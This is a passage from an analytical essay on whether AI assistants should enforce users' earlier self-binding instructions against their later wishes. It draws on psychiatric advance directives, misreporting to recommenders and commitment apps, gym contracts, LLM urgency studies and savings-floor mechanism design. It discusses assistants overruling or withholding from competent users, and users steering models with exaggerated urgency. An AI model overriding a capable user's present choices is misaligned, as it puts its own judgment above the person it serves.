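The largest survey of patients' views comes from the UK, where the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in October 2017. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyses the answers of 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. When asked whether it was a good idea for a person's care plan to apply even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode of illness, 719 (77%) said yes, 120 (13%) were undecided and 90 (10%) said no.

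The researchers then asked people to explain their answers. They received 565 usable explanations, 463 of them from supporters. Many people gave more than one reason.

| Reason or concern | Supporters (463) | Undecided (37) | Opponents (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking is distorted during illness | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| Thinking can be valid during illness | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Practical benefits, such as getting treatment in time | 13% | 5% | 2% |
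| Loss of rights, respect or control | under 1% | 19% | 40% |
| Problems with writing or applying the directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |

One supporter sounded rather like Parfit's Russian, writing that in a depressed or manic state "I'm a different person with different thoughts, feelings and reactions". Another said they would be mortified if anybody followed the wishes they expressed during an episode instead of their plan. Several opponents rejected this picture of illness. One described being happy and productive when manic and worried that a psychiatrist would press them to agree to treatment for it. Another had a controlling family and feared being tied to a plan forever.

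The figures have weaknesses. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed the questionnaire or a parallel one for carers, and those who did may have had unusually strong views. The question also began by saying that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. Most respondents were probably well when they answered, so the survey mainly records the views of the selves who would make the statement, not the selves it would bind.

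However, many respondents knew what compulsory treatment was like. About 36% of the supporters who gave reasons had been detained under mental health law at least once, compared with 25% of the opponents. The supporters' views can't easily be explained by ignorance of what they were agreeing to.

Nearly all supporters gave the reason that illness distorts their thinking, and this is the most important finding for an assistant. Gergel and colleagues conclude that most respondents saw impaired capacity as a condition for using the directive. Supporters were not endorsing a general right to overrule a later self who has thought clearly and changed its mind.

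### Patients who still have capacity

People with borderline personality disorder sometimes ask for similar treatment. The condition involves rapidly changing emotions and strong impulses, often towards self-harm. Psychiatrists in Stockholm have described patients who arrive at an emergency unit and agree to stay only if the hospital detains them, because they don't trust themselves to resist suicidal impulses. Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020) argue in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* that doctors should not agree to this.

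Their main reason is that these patients usually keep their decision-making capacity, even in a crisis. A doctor who detains such a patient after they change their mind is overruling a competent adult. The patient's earlier consent makes this a form of "self-paternalism", but the doctor still has to use force on someone who is able to refuse.

Lundahl and colleagues also doubt that detention helps. Clinical guidelines advise against long hospital stays for this condition and warn that taking over responsibility from patients can weaken their ability to cope with later crises. Lundahl and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor who refuses may fear that the patient will leave and die. They reply that contact with crisis services is itself linked to a higher risk of suicide, though the studies they cite did not examine compulsory care specifically, and the effects of a single night's detention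 are unknown. They think this uncertainty counts against detaining anyone. A doctor who gives more weight to the risk of a preventable death might reasonably conclude the opposite.

Lundahl and colleagues dispute a common defence of self-binding, that the earlier wish is the authentic one. They argue that nobody can reliably tell which of two conflicting wishes is more authentic, and that a destructive wish isn't inauthentic merely because it is destructive. They suspect that people decide which choice would be better for the patient and then call that choice the patient's true wish.

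They take no position on other diagnoses and accept that a directive may be justified when an illness removes a person's capacity to make decisions, as mania can. Most people who use an assistant are closer to the patients in Stockholm, because they still have that capacity. Someone who orders a burger after swearing off fast food may be tempted, tired or inconsistent, but they are still competent to choose their dinner.

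### Which safeguards could an assistant use?

Dutch law involves other people at each stage and limits what the directive can do, rather than relying on the patient's word that their later objections should be ignored. The research on these safeguards concerned hospitals, so applying them to an assistant extends that work.

*Defined triggers* are the easiest to copy, if the assistant can check them. Suppose a user wants any payment above £500 requested between midnight and 6 a.m. held until the next day. The assistant needs to check only the amount and the time. It would struggle with "if I'm being unreasonable", and it should refuse "if I disagree with this", because then any objection would be grounds for ignoring that objection. Even trained staff find loosely worded triggers difficult. One patient told van Melle and colleagues that her directive allowed "a bit of excitement", and that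 it was hard to tell when this became the start of mania. Another said her sister had warned that she was becoming ill, but professionals who had seen her the day before thought nothing was wrong. A few weeks later, it was clear that the sister had been right.

*Capacity tests* are much harder. When a user first asks to be bound, the assistant could ask again a week later and accept the instruction only if the answer was the same. This would filter out passing moods but wouldn't establish capacity. Under the Dutch system, a psychiatrist examines the patient when the instruction comes into force. An assistant may have only a few messages to go on, and if it treated spelling mistakes at two in the morning as a sign of incapacity, it would overrule many people who were merely tired. Lundahl and colleagues note that doctors must presume capacity unless they can show that it is missing. An assistant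 that followed the same principle could rarely overrule anyone. Most supporters in the UK survey based their approval on capacity, the condition an assistant is least able to verify.

*A second signatory* can supply some of the missing judgment. The Russian's wife was well placed to notice whether her husband had become greedy or had thought of a serious objection to his plan, but he made her promise not to use that judgment. An assistant could ask a friend named by the user to approve a binding instruction, and later to judge whether it still fits the circumstances. This would be excessive for dinner orders but might be worthwhile for large payments. Scholten and colleagues warn that relatives and professionals can have their own interests and may put pressure on the person. A present self could also choose a friend who agrees to everything. Dutch patients can't get round the safeguards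 this way, because they also need an independent physician and the medical director.

*Equal steps for binding and unbinding* would prevent the present self from easily gaining a lasting advantage. If a user can bind themselves with one sentence but needs a week and a friend's approval to undo it, the earlier self has far more power than the later one. With equal steps, the assistant also wouldn't have to judge whether a new wish is a temptation or a real change of values. The gambler at the table can't wait a week to cancel, and by morning no longer wants to, whereas the Russian can wait and then cancel if his new views last. The safeguard therefore protects people from brief impulses without holding them to ideals they have given up. It does depend on the signatory being as willing to approve a cancellation as the original request. An expiry date would help if the signatory refused.

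Reviewing the instruction after each use lets the later self correct it. One patient in the Dutch interviews said she learned more each time she fell ill and could then add which medicines she preferred. An assistant that had held back a payment could ask the next day whether the user was glad it had, and suggest changing the rule if not.

A directive can also help without anyone using force. Van Melle and colleagues found that reminding patients of what they wrote when well sometimes persuades them to accept treatment voluntarily. Before ordering the burger, an assistant could show Alice her earlier request in her own words and then let her decide. Alice would then be able to consider her earlier wishes, and the assistant wouldn't have to judge whether she was competent.

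These safeguards apply when a user openly asks the assistant to ignore later objections, but they do much less against a user who claims there won't be any. Someone who finds that a binding instruction requires a week's wait and a friend's signature can instead say they are certain to be happy with the decision, and the assistant may treat this as ordinary information.

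## Do people misreport to systems that act on their behalf?

A user who could escape a safeguard by lying may still tell the truth. Theory shows when a false report would benefit the user, but not how many people would make one.

Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to an assistant that weighs their wishes over time or one that simply obeys, and finding out separately what they really wanted. If people made stronger claims to the weighing assistant than to the obedient one, they would be overstating. If they also promised more often not to change their minds, but changed them just as often as the other group, they would be falsely disowning their later objections. No published experiment seems to have done this. The nearest evidence comes from music players, goal-tracking websites and gyms.

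People also misreport when they have nothing to gain, which is why the obedient assistant matters. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026), researchers gave 108 parents a set of preferences over schools and asked them to submit a ranking to a strategy-proof matching system, where misreporting cannot get anyone a better result. Only 26% submitted the preferences they had been given. The researchers had expected more honesty than under two other systems, but the rates for those were 29% and 23%, too close to tell apart. If people treat an assistant in the same way, many will misreport their wishes even when its rule is strategy-proof.

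People also misreport their wishes by honest mistake. *Should I State or Should I Show?* found that just two observed choices could predict a person's preferences as accurately as the instructions that person had written for an AI. When asked which method would work better, people often picked the less accurate one.

### Listeners who steer what they hear next

The best experiment on how people adapt to a system that learns from them comes from *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built a music player, recruited 750 people to use it and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player picked songs at random whatever anyone clicked, so differences in behaviour between groups had to come from what people believed about the player.

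The researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and gave the rest no new information.

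Listeners who heard that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, against 6.4 for those who heard that listening time mattered. Listeners who expected recommendations also rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, skipped three more within the first five seconds, and spent nearly a fifth less time on each song.

Some of this could be obedience, since people may click a button more often when a researcher mentions it. But the listeners who were told about listening time gave about three fewer ratings than those who were told nothing, although their instructions didn't mention ratings. They seem to have assumed that ratings counted until the researchers implied otherwise.

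But people can rate more songs without lying. A listener might press "like" only for songs they enjoy, and press it more often when they think it matters. Cen and colleagues had no independent measure of anyone's taste, so they couldn't count false ratings. Their experiment shows that people think about how a system learns from them and that a sentence or two can change what they do.

The evidence of actual misreporting comes from a survey conducted afterwards. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up because they loved the band and wanted to hear similar songs. Another sometimes withholds a thumbs-up from a song they like, to stop the artist from filling their feed. Others browse privately or keep several accounts. About 47% of the answers described clear attempts to steer an algorithm, 28% did not, and the rest were unclear. These figures are rough because the question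 included examples of such behaviour, and because the researchers had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points around the 47%.

Most of these people were acting for their later selves. The Blink-182 fan gave a false rating to get better music later, and the listeners who skipped quickly gave up some enjoyment to teach the player their taste. One participant explained that "what I like today might not be what I will like tomorrow". Someone who overstates or disowns a wish instead misleads the assistant to get something now at their later self's expense. The survey therefore shows that many people are willing to send false signals, but not that they would do so to override their own future wishes.

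People may also try harder when they have more to gain. The prospect of recommendations added 4.7 ratings among people who used music services more than once a week, but only 1.5 among other people. An assistant that handles someone's money and holidays for years would give that person a much stronger reason to learn how it works.

### Does steering count as strategy?

The year before Cen and colleagues published their results, three Google researchers wrote that strategic behaviour by users, "if existent at all, is likely to be relatively limited" (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023, *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*). They believed that users rarely consider how a whole recommendation system works, and that those who do game it are often just promoting a favourite artist. They were making a forecast in a paper about research problems and didn't measure how users behave.

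Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Boutilier and colleagues discuss a listener who picks a track they don't especially like so that the system will offer more by the same artist. They call this planning if the listener believes the system is trying to serve them. They would call it strategic if the listener thought the system was pushing certain content regardless of the listener's interests, and picked the track to stop it. So Cen and colleagues count the Blink-182 fan as strategic, but Boutilier and colleagues probably would not.

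An assistant that weighs a person's wishes over time would be hard to classify in this way, because it serves the person but doesn't act only on their current wishes. Someone who wants to go to the seaside and is about to be sent to the mountains could easily think it has an agenda of its own.

Boutilier and colleagues also expect users to place more trust in systems that explain themselves and communicate openly, and so to have less reason to manipulate them. That is plausible, but people can also learn from an explanation what to say. If Aneri's assistant told her the weights it was using, she could work out exactly how low to rate police work to get the conservation job. An assistant that used a median or a menu could explain its rule more safely, because understanding the rule wouldn't help her improve on an honest answer about her present wishes.

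### Press-ups that nobody did

Beeminder, a company that charges users when they miss their own goals, is a closer parallel to Alice and her diet. A user might commit to 100 press-ups a week and type in how many they have done. The website graphs their progress, and if they fall too far behind, they pay the company a sum they have pledged, which can rise after each failure.

The self who made the pledge can't check what the later self does on a Thursday night, so the later self can avoid a charge by entering 15 press-ups they haven't done. This lie is about conduct rather than wishes, but it works much as the lies in earlier sections do, because the system relies on the word of the only self who is there.

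Beeminder admits on its help page *Can't you just lie about your data?* that users can enter false numbers, but says that people who would do so mostly never sign up. On its blog, the company adds that users are proud of their graphs, that some share them with friends, and that a person who cheats once will find it harder to rely on such contracts again. This is the company's own account of its customers, with no figures for how many lie, and a business that depends on honest reports has a reason to present honesty as normal. The point about who signs up wouldn't apply to an assistant that came with everyone's phone.

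Beeminder also takes practical steps against cheating. It can draw data directly from devices such as a Fitbit, and usually overwrites any changes the user makes. Its "No-Excuses Mode" stops users from editing that data or contesting a charge. Users can also hire a partner firm to verify that they have done their tasks. To reduce the temptation to lie, Beeminder lets users cap their pledge before it gets frightening, and someone with a broken foot can ask for a break instead of reporting press-ups they didn't do. An assistant could similarly make legitimate exceptions easy to get, so that people don't have to call every request an emergency.

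Chelsea Miller, who ran Beeminder's customer support, admits that she has entered false data herself and describes how the habit tends to start. In her example, a reminder arrives while the user is watching *Game of Thrones*, so they enter 15 press-ups, intending to do them before bed, and then forget. The next day they have 30 to do. Before long they are entering the minimum every day without doing any press-ups, and the graph no longer reflects what they have done.

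The first entry in that story is more like an overconfident forecast than a planned lie. Similarly, the traveller who promises that the dates of a trip are final may believe it at the time. If assistants' users gradually start misreporting in this way, a warning against dishonesty would come too early for them to think it applied. Miller's remedies were to set a lower target, make up the missing press-ups and switch to automatic data. She also says that some users cheat because they never cared much about the goal, and that they should drop it.

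People who dislike a strict system can also leave it. According to *SwitchTube*, tools that enforce limits more firmly generally cut screen time more, but they often frustrate people into abandoning them. If the users most tempted to lie are also the most likely to quit, the remaining users will seem more honest than the public as a whole. Users might also leave an assistant they cannot fool for one that does what they tell it to.

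### What a request to be bound reveals

Someone's request that an assistant enforce a rule against their later wishes may be poor evidence that they know they have a problem with self-control. This doubt comes from a field experiment at a gym in the American Midwest. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 members a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they visited the gym often enough in the next four weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more, so the obvious reason to accept it was to make oneself exercise.

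Many members accepted. The researchers then offered the same choice with the condition reversed, so that the $80 was payable only to people who visited *fewer* than a certain number of times.

| Number of visits in four weeks | Chose $80 only if they reached it |
|---|---|
| 8 | 64% |
| 12 | 49% |
| 16 | 32% |

Between 27% and 34% took the contracts that committed them to going less often, depending on the number of visits. About half of those who had committed to going more also committed to going less. A lack of self-control can't explain wanting both contracts, though a person might have a reason to want one of them. Carrera and colleagues conclude that many people misjudged what the contracts were worth, and some may tend to accept an unfamiliar offer. The researchers found that confusion between the two kinds of contract couldn't explain the pattern.

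They also showed some members their past attendance and told them that people at this gym tend to overestimate how often they will go. This information made the contracts less popular, when it should have made them more popular if people took them because they understood their own weakness.

The members did have trouble with self-control. Economists model present bias by multiplying all later benefits by a number, β, between 0 and 1. The researchers estimated an average β of 0.55, while members behaved as if they expected it to be 0.84. The researchers also estimated that members valued the long-run benefit of each visit at $9.66. On these estimates, the average member expected that benefit to feel worth about $8.11 when the time came to go, but it felt worth only about $5.31.

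The 12-visit contract also increased attendance, by about 3.5 visits over the four weeks among members randomly assigned to it. But anyone who fell one visit short lost the whole $80. The researchers estimate that people who chose contracts lost between $8 and $19 each on average, depending on the target, even after counting the long-run benefits of exercise.

An assistant should therefore be cautious when a user tells it to ignore later objections. The user may be sincere but may not have thought much about the request. People with long experience of a recurring illness, such as those who sign self-binding directives, probably have better grounds for such requests. The gym results also suggest that an assistant would often be wrong if it relied on users' honest predictions about their future selves, since members overestimated how often they would go even though they had no one to deceive.

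### The deadlines study

The best-known evidence that people benefit from limiting themselves comes from a 2002 paper by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. In one experiment, 60 people had three weeks to proofread three texts. According to the paper, people with a deadline each week made about 136 corrections, people with a single deadline at the end made about 71, and people who set their own deadlines came in between. It seemed that people knew they needed deadlines but didn't set themselves strict enough ones.

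The journal *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, as Retraction Watch reported in *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). The retraction followed a failed replication and an analysis of the original data.

*Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025) recruited 124 people for a similar proofreading task. Around nine in ten of those who could set their own deadlines did so, although missing one would cost them $2 a day. But the kind of deadline had no detectable effect on how many errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. The paper also cites an earlier study that paid people $95 to complete 75 hours of studying in five weeks. Over 60% of those without weekly deadlines finished, compared with about 40% of those who had them.

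Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, examined data files that Hyndman had received from Ariely's email account in 2006. In the group with one final deadline, 18 of the 20 participants had a "twin" who had made the same number of corrections on each of the three texts. Doing well on one text also barely predicted doing well on another, whereas the link was very strong in the replication. The three bloggers concluded that somebody had severely tampered with the data or fabricated them. Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, found their evidence convincing and asked the journal to retract the paper. Ariely (2026), in *An Update*, acknowledged "serious anomalies" but said he couldn't answer the questions they raised from his records or memory.

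Beeminder had cited the paper to support its own case. After the analysis appeared, Beeminder accepted that the study was unreliable and listed other studies, such as ones on smoking and saving, that it still considers sound.

Wertenbroch argues that part of the original idea still holds, because people do choose costly limits for themselves. Hyndman and Bisin's participants did so. However, the gym experiment shows that such choices can be poor evidence of what a person needs, and the replication found no benefit from the deadlines people chose. Many people will probably ask an assistant to restrict their later choices, but they won't necessarily be better off if it agrees.

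### Does it help to tell a language model that something is urgent?

People have more reason to exaggerate if it works. The language models behind today's assistants respond to how people phrase things, but no published test seems to have measured whether a claim of urgency makes a model override what a user wanted earlier. Most of the evidence comes from models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

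The most careful comparison comes from medicine. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite descriptions of patients in more emotional, colloquial language without changing the symptoms. Five models, including GPT-4o, then decided whether each patient could manage at home, should see a doctor in person, or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o agreed with the doctors' majority verdict 91.7% of the time on the original descriptions, but its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points on the emotional ones. Qwen2.5-32B lost 16 points, while the medical model MedGemma-27B, which was less accurate to begin with, lost less than 4.

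Some of that drop may be reasonable, since a more emotional description could suggest a different case. The researchers therefore looked only at cases in which the doctors' majority verdict stayed the same. They averaged the results over all their rewordings, which also included changes of gender and a more anxious tone. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 percentage points of accuracy and Qwen lost 13, while the doctors' accuracy moved by less than one point. Models were already more likely than doctors to recommend unnecessary care, and rewording often made this worse. A patient who wanted more attention might therefore get it by sounding more upset, though none of these patients explicitly said their case was urgent.

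*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can allow for a patient's tendency to exaggerate or play down symptoms. Simulated patients described their symptoms over several messages, some accurately and others with one of these slants, but the urgency of a case didn't depend on the patient's style. Across seven models, the larger ones were better at recognising the style but didn't reliably correct for it when judging urgency. They also tended to push moderately urgent cases towards one extreme or the other. An assistant built on these models might therefore know that its user exaggerates and still give the wrong answer, unlike Crawford and Sobel's receiver, who always discounts a slanted message by the right amount.

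Higher stakes can make a model behave better or worse. *ContextAdapt* (2026) tested 12 models in professional scenarios and found that they behaved appropriately 93.7% of the time when the stakes were high and 83.4% when the stakes were low. But in one set of scenarios about confidentiality, they behaved appropriately 81.0% of the time with high stakes and 95.9% with low stakes. A user who exaggerates the stakes may therefore get more careful help with some requests and worse judgment on others.

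*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) found that nearly all the models it tested gave shorter answers when the prompt sounded urgent. That would suit someone in a hurry, but someone who claims to be in a hurry only to get their way could miss a warning that a longer answer would have included. Users in Cahyono's experiments missed such warnings when their assistants remembered that they liked brief replies.

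A user may be able to change how an assistant weighs their preferences without making a false claim about what they want, now or later. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a prompt could move models between sooner and later rewards. Models built for reasoning, such as DeepSeek-Reasoner, chose the later options when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. If prompts can also push models toward sooner rewards, a user could shift weight from their future selves to their present one by telling an assistant to live for today.

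## Can limits or budgets on strong claims keep reports honest?

Users lose nothing by telling an assistant that something is urgent, so they can say it every time. An assistant could limit the effect of any claim, however strong. It could also ration strong claims, so that making one means giving up another. Economists have studied both ideas, though mostly for savers and committees.

### A savings floor set by an earlier self

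Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, ask how far people should restrict their own later choices if they expect both temptation and real changes in their needs. Removing every choice would keep them from giving in to temptation, but also from responding to an emergency. The model has an earlier and a later self but no assistant. To apply it here, we can let the assistant enforce whatever limits the earlier self sets.

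Suppose again that the person is dividing a bonus. Let c be the share they spend now and k the share they save, so that c + k is at most 1. U(c) is the value of spending c, and W(k) is the value of having k in savings. The present self knows how much it needs to spend, θ, but nobody else can observe this. On average, θ is 1. The two selves judge an outcome as follows:

earlier self's utility = θU(c) + W(k)

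present self's utility = θU(c) + βW(k)

The earlier and present selves agree about how much a need matters. They disagree only because present bias makes the present self multiply the value of savings by β. The earlier self doesn't do this, because the spending and the saving are both in its future.

When the earlier self sets the limits, it knows how likely each value of θ is but not which one will occur. It chooses amounts c(θ) and k(θ) for every need that the present self might report, so as to make its own average utility as high as possible. Honest reporting is best for the present self only if it never prefers the amounts that go with a false report, θ′. Whatever its need, a lie must not gain it more from spending than it loses from savings:

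θ × [U(c(θ′)) − U(c(θ))] ≤ β × [W(k(θ)) − W(k(θ′))]

The assistant can offer the permitted amounts as a menu instead of asking for θ, and the present self's choice will reveal its need.

### Two levels of need

Suppose that θ is 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability, and that U and W are both natural logarithms. If the earlier self could observe θ, it would set c to θ/(1 + θ), which is 4/9 (0.44) for the lower need and 6/11 (0.55) for the higher one.

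If the assistant offers these two amounts, a present self with a need of 0.8 can claim 1.2 and spend 6/11 instead of 4/9. The lie has a benefit and a cost:

gain from spending more = 0.8 × (ln 6/11 − ln 4/9) = 0.8 × 0.2048 = 0.164

loss from saving less = β × (ln 5/9 − ln 5/11) = β × 0.2007

Honesty is best if misreporting would lose at least as much as it gains, which requires a β of at least 0.164/0.2007, or about 0.82. A present self with a need of 1.2 has no reason to understate it, because it would lose 1.2 × 0.2048 = 0.246 by spending less and gain at most 0.201 from the extra savings.

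If β is below 0.82, the assistant has to offer two different amounts. When β is 0.75, the best pair is about 0.47 and 0.56, both slightly more than the earlier self would like. A present self with the lower need would ideally spend 0.52, so 0.47 is too little and 0.56 too much. It likes the two equally, so it has nothing to gain by lying.

| β | Share spent if the need is 0.8 | Share spent if the need is 1.2 |
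|---|---|---|
| 0.82 or more | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 0.67 or less | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At a β of 2/3, the report becomes useless. Dividing the present self's utility by β gives (θ/β)U(c) + W(k), and 0.8 divided by 2/3 is 1.2, so a present self with the lower need ranks the options exactly as the earlier self would for the higher need. If that present self would turn down a larger amount, the earlier self wouldn't consider that amount an improvement either, even when the need really is 1.2. The earlier self might as well fix spending at a half.

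### Why the best plan always includes a floor

Most people's needs come in more than two levels. Amador and colleagues prove that if needs vary continuously up to some maximum, the best plan always includes a savings floor, a minimum the person must save however great a need they claim.

Suppose that needs are evenly spread between 0.5 and 1.5 and that β is 0.8. A present self with a need of 1.3 wants to spend what the earlier self would choose for a need of 1.3/0.8, or about 1.6. The greatest possible need is 1.5, so the earlier self would never choose to spend that much. The same is true for every user with a need above 1.2. To get honest reports from these users, the assistant would have to let those with greater needs spend more, but they would already be spending too much by the earlier self's standards, so it does better to give them all the same amount.

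The best floor affects some smaller needs too. It starts to bind at the need θp where θp/β equals the average of all needs from θp upwards. In this example θp is 1, because 1/0.8 and the average of the needs between 1 and 1.5 are both 1.25. With logarithmic utility, everyone with a need of 1 or more can spend 1.25/2.25 of the bonus, or 0.56, and has to save the other 0.44. Everyone else can spend what they like.

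| β | Share the person must save | How often the floor binds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.46 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 100% |

Nobody gains by lying under such a floor. Users it doesn't constrain already get what they want, and users it holds back would get the same amount whatever they claimed. The drawback is that the assistant can't tell the most urgent needs apart. With a β of 0.8, someone with a need of 1.5 and someone with a need of 1 both spend 0.56, although the earlier self would have wanted 0.60 for the first and 0.50 would have been enough for the second.

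Amador and colleagues find that their results also hold for people who can resist temptation with effort. A floor has the added benefit of sparing these people some of that effort.

### When a floor is not enough

A floor is sometimes the whole of the best plan and sometimes only a part of it. Let F(θ) be the chance that the need is θ or less, and let f(θ) be the density, which measures how common needs close to θ are. Amador and colleagues prove that a simple floor is best exactly when

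F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

never falls as θ rises towards θp. In practice, this means that greater needs may be rarer than smaller ones but mustn't become rarer too abruptly. With a β of 0.8, a 1% increase in need may lower the density by at most 6%. Evenly spread needs pass this test for any β, and nearly all distributions pass it if β is close to 1.

The condition can fail for someone whose requests are mostly routine, with a few real emergencies and very little in between. The assistant can then improve on the floor by removing some of the middle options, so that the user has to choose between a modest amount and a large one. Users who would have chosen something in the middle have to move up or down, and if most of them were near the bottom of the gap, most will move down, which the earlier self prefers. The best design can even include an option that wastes money, such as a savings account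 that charges a penalty for early withdrawal.

The argument for a floor also depends on needs having a maximum. If extreme needs are always possible, the best rule can change. In one example in the paper, greater needs become rarer at a steady rate. With a β of 0.8, the earlier self should set no limit if a need becomes less than 32 times rarer each time it doubles, and should otherwise fix the amount in advance and ignore every claim. An assistant could hardly measure the frequency of once-in-a-lifetime emergencies well enough to know which case applied to its user.

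It would also have to know β. The gym members described earlier behaved as if theirs were 0.84 when it was about 0.55. With evenly spread needs, that mistake would lead them to set a floor of 0.44 instead of the correct 0.49.

If the assistant asks the earlier self how much its needs vary, that self could lie too. It has no reason to lie if the assistant pursues only the earlier self's goals, as the model assumes. But an assistant that also gave weight to present bias as a real preference would set a looser floor than the earlier self wanted. The earlier self could then get a stricter floor by claiming that its needs hardly vary.

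### Making the present self pay

A savings floor can't sort users by need if they care only about the present, because they place no value on savings. *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2008) models the brain as two systems, one of which is this short-sighted. That system knows how strong the current need is but wants only to consume as much and work as little as possible today. The other system plans ahead but doesn't know how strong the need is.

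In slides that present an early version of the model, Brocas and Carrillo (2005) give the short-sighted system a utility of θu(c) − n in each period, where θ is the need to consume, c is consumption and n is work. The planning system adds up these utilities over two periods. If it knew the need, it would have the person work as much as possible in the first period, when earnings can still gain interest, and let consumption depend on the need alone. But it doesn't know the need, and under that plan the short-sighted system would always claim a strong one. The planning system therefore allows more consumption only in return for more work in the same period. Brocas and Carrillo (2006), in a working paper, sum this up as "work more today if you want to consume more today".

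Suppose a takeaway is worth 3 points more than a home-cooked meal to someone with a weak craving, and 6 points more to someone with a strong one. If ordering the takeaway also means doing an extra chore tonight, which takes away 4 points, only the person with the strong craving will order it. This rule works on someone who doesn't care about the future because the chore comes on the same night as the takeaway.

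In a second version of the model, the short-sighted system exaggerates how much it will enjoy consuming. Brocas and Carrillo find that the best rule is then a cap on consumption, much as Amador and colleagues find that the best rule in their model is a minimum level of savings.

The 2005 slides acknowledge that there was no evidence yet for two of the assumptions: that the planning system is in charge, and that only the other system knows the need. An assistant is in the planning system's position whatever the brain is like, because it doesn't know how strong its user's wishes are. The more serious problem is that work is a poor measure of need. Someone who is ill may need a taxi more than anyone, yet be the least able to do a chore in return.

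### Three urgent claims a year

An assistant could instead limit the number of strong claims a user can make, so that making one now leaves one fewer for later. For example, it could let the user call three requests a year urgent and give those requests priority over what the user's past and future selves want.

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) prove in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* that such budgets can work among several people. In their first example, two people choose between two options, and each prefers one with a strength of 1 or 2. In a single decision, both will claim a strength of 2. But if they face two such decisions and each can claim a 2 on only one, each will use it where they care more. Using it on the wrong decision would mean winning the less important one at the expense of the more important one.

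With more decisions, everyone has to report each strength as often as it should occur on average. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that this rule has an equilibrium in which people are as honest as their budgets allow. As the number of decisions grows, the outcomes approach those an efficient designer would choose knowing everyone's true preferences. Jackson and Sonnenschein credit an early version of the idea to the economist Robert Townsend, who in 1982 considered limiting how often a person with a risky income could claim to have had a bad year.

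The budget itself forces some lies. Suppose that a user makes 30 requests a year, each with a one-in-ten chance of being truly urgent, and has to call exactly three of them urgent. In a year with five emergencies, they have to describe two as routine. In a year with only one, they have to describe two routine requests as urgent. On average, about 1.3 of the 30 reports will be false, or 4%. If the assistant sets a budget of 30 claims for ten years instead, the share falls to about 1.4%. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the share of forced lies shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of decisions. (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) later corrected a bound in the paper and confirmed that the share still shrinks to nothing.)

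If the assistant treated three as a maximum rather than a requirement, the user would never have to invent an emergency. But in about 35% of years they would still have more than three real emergencies.

These figures assume, as the theorem does, that emergencies are independent, but they often come together. Someone with a dying parent may need to book a flight and a hotel and cancel a week of meetings, all within two days. They could save claims by putting everything into one urgent message, but then other users could do the same for a beach holiday. The assistant also has to know how often a particular person's requests are really urgent. It can count past claims, but some may have been exaggerated.

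### Who pays for a spent claim?

Jackson and Sonnenschein also use the word "selves", but for the different preferences that one person might turn out to have on different decisions. That person adds up the results of all the decisions, and so has good reason to use the budget carefully. Their extension of the theorem to decisions made over time holds only if people discount the future very little.

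Jimenez Gomez (2023), in *Evolution of Self Control*, applies the same idea within one mind. One part of the mind knows more than the rest about local social norms, and linking its decisions makes it accountable for them as a group. An assistant that rationed strong claims over a year would have a harder problem, because a claim the present self uses in January is unavailable to a later self in June.

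Suppose the user has one claim left. Using it today is worth 1. If they save it, it has a 50% chance of being worth 3 later and a 50% chance of being worth nothing, so saving it is worth 1.5 on average. A user without present bias saves the claim. A user with a present-bias factor (β) of 0.5 values saving it at only 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so they use it today.

The effect can be large over a year. Suppose the user gets one claim each January and makes one request a month, and the claim's value on each request is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A person without present bias would use the claim in January only if it were worth at least 0.87, which happens 13% of the time. Over the year, they would get an average of 0.88 from it.

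If β is 0.5, and each self knows that the later ones will be just as impatient, January's self uses the claim on anything worth more than about a third. The claim has a 67% chance of being gone by the end of January and a 96% chance by the end of March, and its average value falls to 0.67. The budget stops the user from calling everything urgent, but after March it usually leaves an honest user with no way to report a real emergency.

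### Saving votes without borrowing them

One remedy is to hand out strong claims gradually. If the assistant gave the user one every four months, the user couldn't use up the claims meant for summer and autumn in January. Unused claims could still carry over.

*Storable votes* (Casella, 2005) proposes this kind of system for committees. Each member gets one new vote at every meeting and can either use it or save it. Members can't borrow votes from later meetings. One reason Casella gives is that borrowing would let current appointed or elected members take power from their successors. The same reason applies to a person's successive selves, since each makes the decisions only for a while.

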